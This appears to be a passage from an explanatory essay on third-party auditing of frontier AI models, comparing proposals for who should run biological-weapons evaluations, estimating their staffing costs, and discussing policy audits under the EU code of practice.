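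The proposals differ most on who should run the biological-weapons test. Stein and colleagues want a public body involved because a mistake could kill many people and the results are sensitive. Brundage and colleagues would trust private auditors with secure access. Thurnherr and colleagues show that both can be partly right, because the test has several parts. They would have government institutes design the tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced weapons. These tests may require classified information and deep access to the model.

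Thurnherr and colleagues would fund several outside groups to test for the danger that a model helps people use information that is already public. These groups could run "uplift studies", which measure how much better people do at a relevant task with the model's help. Governments might also require companies to develop some tests that others can verify. This division makes good use of the few officials with security clearances and lets several independent teams test for the same danger.

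The test is also expensive. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that within one to three years, expert attacks on a single model could take 10 to 100 people a month, if the risks proved serious. For 30 models a year, that would mean

30 × 10 to 30 × 100 = 300 to 3,000 person-months,

or between 25 and 250 people working full-time. A well-funded institute could manage the lower figure alone, but at the higher one it would need private help or would have to test only the most worrying models. That makes a reliable benchmark in the first stage more important.

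Auditing a developer's safety policy looks like ordinary work for private auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that documenting the developer's procedures and judging the evidence takes 4 to 34 person-weeks, excluding project management. Auditors in other industries have long dealt with similar questions, such as who approved a decision and whether that person had seen the relevant results.

The European code gives part of this job to the company itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: owning risks, overseeing them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Assurance staff can see far more of the company's daily work than an outsider, so they are a useful source of evidence for an outside auditor. But they are a poor substitute for one,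 because the same managers employ them and the people they check.

An audit against a developer's policy covers only the risks in that policy. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A developer could pass an audit of its policy on weapons while its model discriminated against job applicants. Outside researchers could look for harms that the policy omits.

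Dividing the jobs creates a further difficulty because the policy audit depends on the result of the weapons test. Suppose the policy forbids releasing any model that gives amateurs serious help with a biological weapon. A private auditor has to know whether the model crossed that line, but if a government team did the test, the result may be classified. The team could tell the auditor only whether the model crossed the line, which would reveal very little about the test itself. But the auditor would have to trust the team's judgement, and the developer and the government would need to have agreed beforehand on what counts as serious help. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, one private auditor could do both jobs and avoid this problem, provided some of its staff had security clearances.
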